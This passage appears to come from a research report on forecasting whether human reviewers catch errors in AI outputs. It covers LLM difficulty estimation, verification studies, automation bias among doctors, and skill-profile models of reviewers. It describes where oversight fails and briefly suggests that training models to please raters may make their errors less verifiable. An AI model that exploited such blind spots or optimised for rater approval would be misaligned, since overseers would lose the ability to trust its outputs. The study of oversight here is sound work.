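A forecaster can also ask a language model what share of people will get a question right, or show it two questions and ask which is harder. *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on primary-school mathematics. The study used 60 questions from each of six topics in a Dutch learning system where thousands of pupils had already answered them. Three language models rated the questions without seeing the correct answers or any examples.

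The direct estimates had an average rank correlation with the real difficulties of 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the comparisons it was 0.73. To turn comparisons into a scale, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A is harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_A − b_B)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the person. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 60 questions make 1,770 pairs and 300 would make 44,850, but a sample of pairs may be enough. Direct estimates improved to 0.67 when the prompt included two questions of known difficulty and the researchers averaged over the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer.

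Both methods did worst on word problems, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.62. Most AI outputs that need human review resemble word problems more than bare sums. The study also tested only how well the methods ranked questions by difficulty. Comparisons give only relative difficulty, so converting them into a catch rate requires including some items of known difficulty.

A model's direct estimates of difficulty can be badly off even when they rank the questions informatively. Xiong and colleagues asked 12 language models to place medical questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, where the average should be about 50. On an exam for physician assistants, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating was 12 and its highest was 58, but its ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the real difficulties. Claude Opus 5 had the highest correlations, 0.49 on that exam and 0.44 on the medical licensing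 exam. Both are higher than those of the earlier systems, although the models had no training for the task. They were, however, given the correct answers.

Whether a strong model can judge what weaker people find hard seems to depend on the subject. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* tested 21 model configurations on four exams and found an average rank correlation of 0.28. The researchers concluded that greater capability does not reliably help. Their results for four OpenAI models, listed here from oldest to newest, show why:

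| Model | Medical licensing exam | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

In medicine, the newer models were better at predicting difficulty, and the result for Claude Opus 5, on 201 questions from the same set, continues the trend. On school mathematics, GPT-5 did worst. This may be because a model needs some knowledge to recognise a hard medical question, but once every question in a subject is trivial for it, it has trouble telling which ones pupils find harder. The study offers some support for this "curse of knowledge". The models also agreed with one another more than with the students, so averaging several models would not remove the error.

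Even within one subject, a method that works for one group of people can fail for another. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a language model read university programming problems with a reference solution and rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. On 79 problems from 11 exams in a data structures course, the ratings had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the share of students who solved each problem, where −1 would be a perfect reversed order. On 106 problems from an introductory course, the correlation was only −0.55. Across the introductory course's 16 exams, an exam's average rating had almost no relation to how well the class did, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the classes. The ratings were also inconsistent. Of the 13 problems that appeared more than once in identical form, five received different ratings.

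### Using models as test-takers

A forecaster can estimate how hard questions are by having models answer them, instead of asking a model for its opinion. The simplest method is to give the questions to many models and treat the ones most models get wrong as hard. Another is to have one model answer as students of different abilities. A third uses the probability a single model assigns to the right answer.

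*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* used the third method with 18 models on 1,053 multiple-choice questions in reading, history and economics. The larger models put nearly all the probability on one option, whereas pupils' answers were more spread out. The researchers corrected for this by fitting the spread of the models' probabilities to the pupils' own answers, an advantage the models would not have on new questions. Even then, the correlations with human difficulty were only 0.32 to 0.56 on the most favourable set of questions and lower on most others. The researchers advise against replacing pilot tests with the models without first adapting them to the task.

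In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, telling a model to role-play a weak or average student sometimes improved its difficulty ratings and sometimes made them worse. Averaging the ratings from all the roles raised the overall correlation with human difficulty from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The models' own mistakes on the questions matched human difficulty less well than their ratings did, and the models kept getting questions right while playing a weak student.

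Yan and colleagues had more success in a small trial, in which ten models and 120 students took the same eight-problem programming exam. The models' pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the students'. But nine of the ten models solved a problem that only 1.7% of the students solved, so using the models' pass rate to predict the students' would have given an error of nearly 90 percentage points. The method also becomes less informative as models improve, because it can't distinguish the difficulty of questions that every model answers correctly. In this trial, all ten models solved the same five of the eight problems, although the students' pass rates on those five ranged from 25% to 96%.

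### Discovering the features

Difficulty estimates from embeddings and ratings don't show why an item is hard. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) cite this as the reason for their method, which automates the part of Fischer's approach that experts used to do. They estimated the difficulty of each question in three sets of reasoning questions from the answers of thousands of language models. They then showed another language model groups of 20 hard and 20 easy questions, or five pairs, and asked it to propose explanations for the difference. They merged duplicate explanations and had a further model mark which questions fitted each one. Finally, they used regression to select the explanations that best predicted difficulty, which they kept as features.

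The results resemble the rows of Fischer's table, with a difficulty value for each feature. Grade-school mathematics problems that required deriving a rate or percentage were 2.0 points harder on the Rasch scale than the rest. Logic puzzles that involved ordering at least five things were 1.4 points harder. The researchers also edited questions to add or remove a feature and found that the difficulty moved in the expected direction, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation alone. On new questions, the discovered features predicted difficulty about as well as the best opaque methods, or better. Their predictions were weakest on a set of common-sense questions about what a missing word refers to.

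One of the features discovered was an error in the reference answer. It affected about 1% of the mathematics test questions but raised their apparent difficulty by 3.7 points, more than any other feature. So when nearly all reviewers seem to misjudge an output, they may be right and the answer key wrong.

These difficulties all came from language models. Xiong and colleagues tried a related method with human data. They showed Claude Opus 5 several hundred medical questions with their real difficulties and asked it to write a guide to what makes them hard. The guide gave little weight to a question's length and attributed difficulty to misleading clues, several options that a doctor could defend, and facts that the examinee could not work out from the case. These hypotheses are sensible but added little predictive power. With the guide, Opus 5 sorted the licensing questions into five difficulty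 bands more accurately, but its rank correlation stayed at 0.44. The other commercial models ranked questions less accurately with the guide than without it.

### Predicting one person's mistake

The methods described so far predict how hard an item is for a whole group. Two studies instead predicted whether a particular person would make a mistake on a particular item.

Falessi, Golia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literacy*, asked 1,083 people four questions about each of eight charts. They tried to predict each answer from 22 facts available beforehand, including the person's age, education, experience with charts and score so far, as well as seven experts' opinion of the question's difficulty and the question's Rasch difficulty. The best model was a simple logistic regression, with a median AUROC of 0.72.

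Rasch difficulty alone did almost as well as all 22 facts together. The experts' opinion came second, and the person's score so far came third, becoming more useful as the survey went on. Self-reported experience with charts contributed little. The researchers calculated the Rasch difficulty for each person from everyone else's answers to the same question, so none of the questions were new. For a new chart, only the experts' opinion would exist, and the researchers don't report how accurate predictions from that alone would be.

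Even a perfect forecast of difficulty could not have reached an AUROC near 1, so 0.72 is better than it looks. The item difficulties in the study had a standard deviation of 1.09. If equally able people faced items with this spread of difficulty and got about half of them right, a forecaster who knew every difficulty exactly would reach an AUROC of about 0.75, because many of the answers would be close to a coin toss.

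Chess provides far more data and an exact answer key. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. A move is a blunder if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. The researchers had 24.6 million such decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments. Their main measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. A simple formula fitted the blunder rates well:

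P(blunder) = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a particular sound move than a particular blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

Though Anderson and colleagues don't present it this way, the formula is a Rasch model in which a single feature determines the difficulty. Rearranging it gives

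log-odds of a sound move = ln c − ln(β / (1 − β))

so ability is ln c, or 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players, and difficulty is the log-odds of blundering with a random move. Fischer's approach therefore works very well in at least one domain where the right feature is known and measurable.

Difficulty mattered more than skill or time. Among amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased errors more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, a huge gap in playing strength. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In three-minute games, blunders rose steeply when players had less than about ten seconds left, but having more time than that made little difference. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to get it wrong, even in the same position, presumably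 because they slow down when they don't know what to do. Long deliberation by a reviewer could likewise be a sign that they are more likely to make a mistake.

Stronger players made fewer blunders in most positions, but more in a few common ones. A Rasch model can't represent this, because in it higher ability always raises the chance of a correct answer. The previous section treated an output on which strong reviewers did worse than weak ones as a reason to suspect the answer key. But the chess answer key is exact, so such reversals can also be real.

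The main limitation of blunder potential for review work is that calculating it requires knowing which moves are blunders. A forecaster rarely has comparable knowledge about an AI output.

### What these accuracies permit

The most realistic use of predicted difficulty is to rank outputs within a familiar kind of work and a familiar group of reviewers. Suppose an organisation can recheck only a fifth of its outputs and picks those with the highest predicted difficulty. If predicted and true difficulty both follow bell curves, the rank correlation between them determines what share of the truly hardest fifth it will find. Picking at random would find 20%.

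| Rank correlation | Example | Share of the hardest fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Average language model on four exams | 33% |
| 0.44 | Claude Opus 5 on the medical licensing exam | 41% |
| 0.73 | Pairwise comparison of school mathematics questions | 60% |
| 0.87 | Language model's ratings in a data structures course | 73% |

Even the weakest of these improves on chance, and ratings from a language model cost little. But predictions that have a correlation of 0.44 with actual difficulty still miss most of the hardest items and leave about 80% of the variation in difficulty unexplained. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, that corresponds to the error of 0.9 in the invented case, where the forecast for a single output could have been anything from 13% to 48%. An estimate that imprecise can help set priorities, but it can't justify telling a customer that there is a 27% chance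 the reviewer will miss the error in a given output.

A rough prediction of difficulty becomes more useful once a few reviewers have given verdicts. In the previous section's example, three average reviewers missed an error. The analyst had started by assuming the error was of average difficulty and, after the three misses, estimated that the next average reviewer had a 29% chance of catching it. If the analyst starts instead from a predicted difficulty of 1.5, with an error of 0.9, the estimate falls to 14%. Predicting difficulty from the output's features keeps the analyst from assuming that a deceptive output is ordinary just because few people have reviewed it. Ge and colleagues found a similar benefit with new AI agents. Predicting an agent's ability from its components was as accurate as estimating it from about ten randomly chosen tasks.

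The accuracies do not carry over to new kinds of work or new groups of people, as the results for unfamiliar benchmarks and for the introductory programming course show. They also do not establish that anyone can predict how hard an output is to check, because the test-takers in the exam, programming and chess studies solved problems themselves rather than judging answers written by an AI. Solving and checking are different skills, so an organisation that wants forecasts for its reviewers can use these methods but has to fit the weights to verdicts on AI outputs. It also needs separate weights for wrong and right outputs, since a fluent justification that hides an error in a wrong answer may help a reviewer accept a correct one.

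## What makes an AI's error hard to catch

A task that is hard to solve can have an answer that is easy to check. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) scored tasks from 0 to 100 by the percentage of ordinary people that survey respondents thought would fail. Unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" into an English word scored 97, but anyone can check the answer "acknowledgements" by comparing the letters. Naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea, a town in Spain, is about as hard, with a score of 93, and a reviewer would need a map and population figures to tell whether a plausible answer is right.

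The methods in the previous section mostly predicted how hard a task is to solve. The evidence suggests that this doesn't closely track how hard its answer is to check, so a forecaster can't simply reuse those predictions. It also suggests that some of the best predictors of a missed error have little to do with how hard the task was.

### When the task gets harder

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and tasks such as alphabetizing a patient's drugs. For most of these, they estimated difficulty from a simple feature, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. In a second survey, participants, most of whom had no special expertise, marked each model output as correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or said they were unsure.

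The models made more mistakes as the tasks got harder, but people did not reject more of the answers. They could recognise a hard question but still often accepted a wrong answer to it. They typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for right ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were safe to leave to human checking, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues attribute to both being generally easy to verify.

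The study is out of date as a description of AI, because its newest models date from mid-2023 and it left out systems that use tools or reason at length. But it found a change in how models fail that still matters to reviewers. The earliest models often produced something that was not an answer, while later ones gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Non-answers are easy to spot, so the models' failures became harder to catch even as their accuracy improved.

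In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language models that checked other models' work rejected more right answers on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. Fifteen models attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, 64 times each, and their average success rate on a problem was used as the measure of its difficulty. The same models then judged a sample of the answers, half of them right where possible, without seeing the correct answer.

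One possible explanation is that these verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare answers. The table shows the results for a hypothetical reviewer who accepts an answer only if it matches their own, assuming two wrong answers match one time in ten.

| Chance the reviewer solves the task | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 4% |
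| 30% | 70% | 7% |

When a task is hard for this reviewer to solve, almost all the resulting errors are false rejections, because a reviewer who gets the task wrong will usually disagree with the AI whether or not the AI is right. The exception is when both tend to make the same mistake, which leads the reviewer to accept the AI's wrong answer. If their answers match half the time when both are wrong, the reviewer in the last row accepts 35% of wrong answers instead of 7%. A popular misconception is therefore much harder to catch than an equally serious slip that nobody else would make.

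The people in the 2024 study apparently weren't working this way, or their rejections would have risen with difficulty too. They may have read the answer and accepted it unless something looked wrong. An organisation therefore has to know how its reviewers check answers before it uses how hard a task is to solve in a forecast, since the same hard task can lead one reviewer to reject a correct answer and another to miss an error.

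Some evidence suggests that people get worse at verifying solutions as problems become more complex. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot survey of 23 people at a German campus and describes a verification deficit that grows with complexity. The share who believed a solution was correct exceeded the share who were actually correct by as much as 81 percentage points. Because the survey used a small convenience sample and no statistical tests, the成 result is a hypothesis for a larger study and does not give forecasters a usable weight for complexity.

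### Justifications that help and justifications that persuade

Most AI answers come with reasons, and a reviewer may end up judging the reasons instead of the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call an answer's errors verifiable if its justification helps people tell whether it is right. To measure this they first ask a rater to judge the bare answer. They sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater accepted it. Then a rater sees the justification as well, and the score is the average share of correct verdicts across the four groups:

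v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

FP stands for wrong answers that the first rater accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FN for right answers rejected and TP for right answers accepted. Someone who reads the justifications and accepts every answer scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 on these groups, an average of 0.5. Someone who ignores the justifications and repeats the first rater's verdicts scores 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also averages 0.5. The average rises above 0.5 only if the justifications help people correct some of the first rater's mistakes without leading them to reverse too many correct verdicts.

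For Tulu 3.1, a small open model, the score was 0.685 on questions chosen because they tempt models into confident mistakes. In the two groups where the rater had misjudged the answer on its own, seeing the justification led to a correct verdict 42% and 51% of the time. In the two groups where the rater had judged the answer correctly, the verdict was still correct 89% and 92% of the time. So about half of the mistaken verdicts stayed wrong after the rater saw the justification, and about a tenth of the correct ones became wrong.

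Those raters were language models. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English. Working without paper or a calculator, each student judged 16 answers to competition mathematics problems, half with a justification and half without. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. The difference is too small to show that justifications do harm. With roughly 144 judgments in each condition, its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, even if each student's verdicts are independent of one another. The result does make it unlikely that justifications helped these students much.

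Half of the answers were wrong by design, so reviewers could also have accepted more answers without any change in overall accuracy. Zhu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. In signal detection terms, those explanations made reviewers less ready to reject answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

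Justifications helped weaker checkers more. The three language models used as raters were right 55% of the time when they had to judge a bare answer immediately, and 85% of the time when the answer came with a justification. But they also reached 85% on bare answers when they could reason first. A justification helped them about as much as doing some reasoning themselves, which may be why it didn't help students who could already do that reasoning.

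The invented example in the previous section added half a point of difficulty for a "fluent justification", but the evidence for such an effect is weak. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications in a numbered, formal or simpler style. On grade-school problems, all three styles lowered verifiability for each of three models, by between 0.015 and 0.080, while on competition problems the changes were small and mixed. Making the less confident answers sound uncertain helped little, with the best gain typically below 0.02. Hedging every answer did at least as well, because the models' confidence often didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

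Adding new information did help. In one method, a model compared an answer with alternative attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to show where they disagreed. This raised verifiability on both mathematics sets for all three models, by 0.024 to 0.083. It gave no consistent gain on factual questions, where verifiability improved only after a stronger model had checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. A forecaster should therefore record what the reviewer can check an output against, such as a test result or a disagreement between attempts, before measuring the output's style. These comparisons all used language models as raters, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

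### Better models make less obvious mistakes

An organisation always knows in advance which model wrote an output, which is true of few other predictors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers were much less likely to catch an error when a stronger model had made it, but only slightly more likely to accept a right answer. When GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the accuracy gap between a small Gemma model and one three times its size shrank by 76%, because the small model's mistakes were easier to catch.

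Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern across seven models and five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have the least verifiable answers, and the difference was mainly in their wrong answers. This may be partly because better models no longer make the obvious blunders, so their remaining mistakes are subtler on average. Training that teaches a model to please its raters could also contribute.

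Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an old model is wrong on 20% of outputs and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so errors pass on 6% of outputs. If its successor is wrong on 5% and reviewers catch only 40% of its errors, errors pass on 3%. A forecaster who kept the old catch rate would expect only 1.5%. Forecasters therefore need new verdicts for each new model to re-estimate the catch rate. It is uncertain how much of this applies to human reviewers, because both studies compared models using verdicts from language models.

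### What experts overlook

Expert reviewers supply better evidence about the errors themselves. In *EduPanel*, 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI's scores for 12 teaching videos, and the researchers had replaced some scores, which ran from 1 to 5, with others at least two points away. The experts' catch rate of 44% and false-rejection rate of 10% correspond to a d′ of about 1.1. How far the planted score lay from the original made a large difference:

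| Size of the planted error | Catch rate | d′ (at 10% false rejections) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

Nobody knows the size of an error before finding it, so a forecaster has to average the catch rate over the error sizes that the AI is likely to produce. If half of its errors are two points off, 30% are three and 20% are four, the expected catch rate is 38%. If 80% of a better model's errors are two points off, 15% are three and 5% are four, the expected rate falls to 32%, although the experts are no less skilled.

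Both figures are probably too high for everyday work. The researchers excluded planted errors that a viewer could recognise only with outside knowledge, and experts can miss errors of that kind. The narration of one video, a lesson on cell division, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, an error the researchers had not planted. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the point. The AI flagged the error. Errors were also unusually common in the study, since the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores. They had also warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them.

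The AI's scores had little influence on these reviewers, who had already scored every video themselves. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Keeping their own score was often the right response to a planted error, so the low revision rate doesn't mean that they failed to act on errors they had noticed.

### Doctors with a failing assistant

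*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that found a much stronger pull. The researchers asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy with each set of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

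The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the doctors caught 58% of the errors in that block. Tossing a coin would have caught about 50%.

Half of the doctors had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, a safeguard that hospitals and designers often propose to stop the AI's answer from anchoring the doctor's. It did not help. In the last block, these doctors' final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for doctors who saw the recommendation first. Their initial answers had not become significantly worse over the four blocks, so the drop must have come largely from changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own diagnoses also fell sooner than their trust in the AI.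 A reviewer's stated self-doubt may therefore reflect disagreement with the AI more than weakness in their own judgment.

Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The study found no effect of professional experience on the results, though it could have missed a modest one because the sample was small and mixed. Still, the finding doesn't support using job titles as a proxy for checking skill.

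The trial's last block is hard to interpret because the blocks always came in the same order and, in the last one, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture as an extra warning. They can't say which of the changes produced the result. It is also unclear why these doctors deferred to the AI when the teaching experts did not. The instructions may have contributed, because one group had heard that the AI was 96% accurate and the other that it could be wrong. If so, what an organisation tells reviewers about a system helps predict whether they will defer to it, and is unusually easy to record.

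### Rare errors and little time

The doctors failed to adjust when errors became common. In everyday review, by contrast, errors are so rare that people may stop looking for them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that this could happen once AI is right often enough. The worry is reasonable, but no published experiment seems to have varied how often an AI's outputs were wrong and measured how many of the errors people caught.

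Signal detection theory predicts that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as errors get rarer, because the best threshold for rejecting an output rises. The reviewers with a d′ of 1.9 in the earlier tables would catch 42% of errors if a tenth of the outputs were wrong, but only 7% if one in a hundred were. This assumes that a missed error is no worse than a false rejection, which is seldom true in medicine or security. Even so, a low catch rate can come from sensible behaviour as well as from boredom.

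People respond only slightly to the error rate they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of one use at the same success rate |
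|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The bids fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference, so a mistake on an easy task may not make people especially wary. The experiment measured how willing people were to rely on the tool, so it doesn't show whether those who relied on it more checked its work less carefully.

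The evidence on time pressure is even thinner. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that argues, without measurements, that effective oversight requires time to assess outputs, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Schlicker and colleagues expect time pressure to make oversight harder but did not test this. The best measurements come from the chess study in the previous section, where time mattered little until about the last ten seconds.

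Lack of time can't explain most of the missed errors described here. The doctors could replay each recording as often as they liked. The mathematics students averaged about a minute and a half per item, including the time they spent rating their confidence, although the software did not warn them until three minutes had passed. Giving reviewers more time might therefore help little unless they had been working in a great rush.

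### Separating the reviewer from the tools

Many reviewers now use an automated checker, such as a code scanner or a second language model. Their catch rate then reflects both their own skill and the tool's, so a forecast based on it will fail when the tool changes or breaks. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a way to separate the two.

Their method uses a property of d′. If two sources of evidence are independent and a reviewer combines them as well as possible, their squared sensitivities add up:

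d′²(together) = d′²(person alone) + d′²(checker alone)

An organisation can therefore measure how much the checker adds by testing the same people with and without it and subtracting one catch rate from the other. It can also test people with no training for the task, to find how much of the unaided catch rate comes from training. The table shows an example from Gan and Gan's simulation, with every catch rate calculated at a false-rejection rate of 5%.

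| Who checks | Catch rate | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people alone | 13% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trained reviewers alone | 50% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Trained reviewers with the checker | 91% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

The training contributes 2.46 and the checker 6.25. Testing the checker by itself shows whether people make full use of it. Suppose the trained reviewers in the table caught only 80% of errors with the checker's help. Their joint d′² would be about 6.2, no more than the checker achieves alone, even though the reviewers catch half of the errors without it. Either the reviewers were deferring to the checker or both were picking up the same evidence. We can't tell which from the subtraction, but either way the organisation is paying for reviewers who add nothing. A checker can also make people worse, which makes its contribution negative.

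The method depends on the evidence being independent, but a capable model's subtle error may well look right to a person and to an AI checker for the same reasons. It also needs many test cases. With 100 wrong and 100 right outputs, the standard error of d′ in this example is about 0.25. Increasing only the right outputs to 400 reduces it to 0.16, because at a low false-rejection rate most of the uncertainty comes from the right outputs. Where natural errors are too rare, Gan and Gan suggest planting them. Their test would then solve an earlier problem with planted errors, where a model corrected all of them, so no one could see what the person contributed.

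People can also get worse at catching errors unaided, and a working checker hides the decline. In the simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 87% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99% and 21.5%. The second figure is so low because the organisation no longer finds it worthwhile to keep its people in practice. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, but Gan and Gan also cite real cases. After clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, doctors' detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could partly explain the drop.

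They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. This may help explain why experience made no difference among the doctors. Years in a profession are a poor measure of whether someone has recently practised the skill being tested. An organisation can instead look up how many outputs a reviewer checked without assistance last month.

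### Candidate predictors

The table lists the features that a forecast could use. "Fewer caught" means a lower catch rate. A predictor that nobody can know before the review can still help design planted errors or average over the errors an AI is likely to make.

| Predictor | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence | Known before review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task is hard to solve | More right outputs rejected by language models, with no clear change in errors caught; people's rejections do not rise | Good for language models, limited for people | Roughly, from the task |
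| Answer is hard to confirm without outside facts or tools | Fewer caught | Moderate: people did best on sums and anagrams, but no experiment isolated this feature | Usually |
| A stronger model wrote the output | Fewer caught | Good for language models as reviewers; untested on people | Yes |
| Output comes with a justification | Little change for able students; helps weaker checkers | Weak: 19 students, plus language models | Yes |
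| Polished style or hedged wording | Small and inconsistent | Moderate, from language models only | Yes |
| Output shows disagreements between attempts, or fact-check results | More caught, depending on the subject | Moderate, from language models only | Yes, if the organisation produces them |
| Error is large | More caught | Moderate: 12 experts and 26 planted errors | No |
| Error needs specialist knowledge to recognise | Fewer caught | Weak: one clear case that 12 experts missed | Partly, from the subject |
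| Reviewer sees a wrong AI recommendation | Accuracy falls below the unaided level | Moderate: one trial with 48 doctors | No, since nobody yet knows that it is wrong |
| Reviewer judges before seeing the AI's answer | No improvement, possibly worse | Weak to moderate: same trial, 24 doctors in each group | Yes |
| Reviewer has long professional experience | No effect found | Weak: same trial, too small to exclude a modest effect | Yes |
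| Reviewer has recently practised without assistance | More caught | Indirect: pilots and bowel examinations | Yes, from work records |
| Errors are rare | Fewer caught | Theory only | Roughly, from past audits |
| Reviewer has very little time | Fewer caught | Indirect: chess | Yes |

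## Working out which checking skills a reviewer lacks

Cognitive diagnosis models replace a single ability score with a profile that lists which named skills a reviewer has and which they lack. The profile can show that one reviewer struggles with statistics and another with the subject matter, which a single score can't.

### From skills to catch rates

The analyst first makes a table, called a Q-matrix, of the skills needed to catch each error. In this invented example, reviewers check AI-written analyses of medical data, which takes three skills: statistics, code reading and domain knowledge (here, medicine). The organisation plants six errors, and the last column shows how one reviewer did.

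| Planted error | Statistics | Code reading | Domain knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a p-value of 0.20 significant | 1 | 0 | 0 | Caught |
| Loop skips the last row of data | 0 | 1 | 0 | Caught |
| Calls a normal blood pressure dangerous | 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed |
| Code runs a paired test on unpaired data | 1 | 1 | 0 | Caught |
| Adjusts for a side effect of the treatment | 1 | 0 | 1 | Missed |
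| Code reads glucose levels in the wrong unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | Caught |

The best-known model is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It has two catch rates for each error:

P(correct) = 1 − s, if the reviewer has every required skill

P(correct) = g, otherwise

The slip rate s is the chance that a reviewer misses an error despite having the skills needed to catch it, and the guess rate g is the chance of catching it without them. Suppose s = 0.1 and g = 0.2 for all six errors. A reviewer who knows statistics and can read code but lacks domain knowledge has a 90% chance of catching each error that needs only those two skills, and a 20% chance of catching each error that needs domain knowledge.

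DINA assumes that having one of two required skills is no better than having neither. DINO, its "or" version, assumes that any one of the listed skills is enough. DINO would suit an error such as an impossible survival rate, which a statistician could spot from the output's table and a doctor from experience. G-DINA makes neither assumption and estimates a separate catch rate for every combination of the listed skills. The table below compares the three models on an error for which the listed skills are statistics and code reading. The G-DINA rates are invented.

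| Reviewer has | DINA | DINO | G-DINA (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Statistics only | 20% | 90% | 30% |
| Code reading only | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

G-DINA includes the other two models as special cases, but it takes more verdicts to fit because it needs four rates for an error that requires two skills to catch and eight for one that requires three. All three models assume that a reviewer either has a skill or lacks it. Versions that allow partial mastery come close to item response theory with several abilities instead of one, according to *A Comparison of Mixed and Partial Membership Diagnostic Classification Models*.

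### Inferring a profile

Three skills make eight possible profiles. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one after the test:

P(profile | results) ∝ P(profile) × P(results | profile)

If all eight profiles are equally likely beforehand, only the last term matters. For a reviewer who has only the statistics and code-reading skills, the chance of the six results above, in order, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.093. Dividing this by the total for all eight profiles, 0.113, gives an 83% probability that the reviewer has this profile.

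| Profile | Chance of these results | Probability of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and code reading | 0.0933 | 83% |
| All three skills | 0.0066 | 6% |
| Statistics only | 0.0046 | 4% |
| Code reading only | 0.0046 | 4% |
| Code reading and domain knowledge | 0.0026 | 2% |
| The other three profiles together | 0.0012 | 1% |

Catching the glucose error takes domain knowledge, but given the two misses, the reviewer more likely caught it by luck. The probabilities of the profiles that include domain knowledge add up to an 8% chance that the reviewer has it.

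To forecast a new verdict, the analyst averages over the profiles:

P(catch) = g + (1 − s − g) × P(reviewer has every required skill)

The reviewer has an 82% chance of catching a new error if doing so requires statistics and code reading, but a 26% chance if it requires domain knowledge. The raw catch rate, four out of six, would have given 67% for both.

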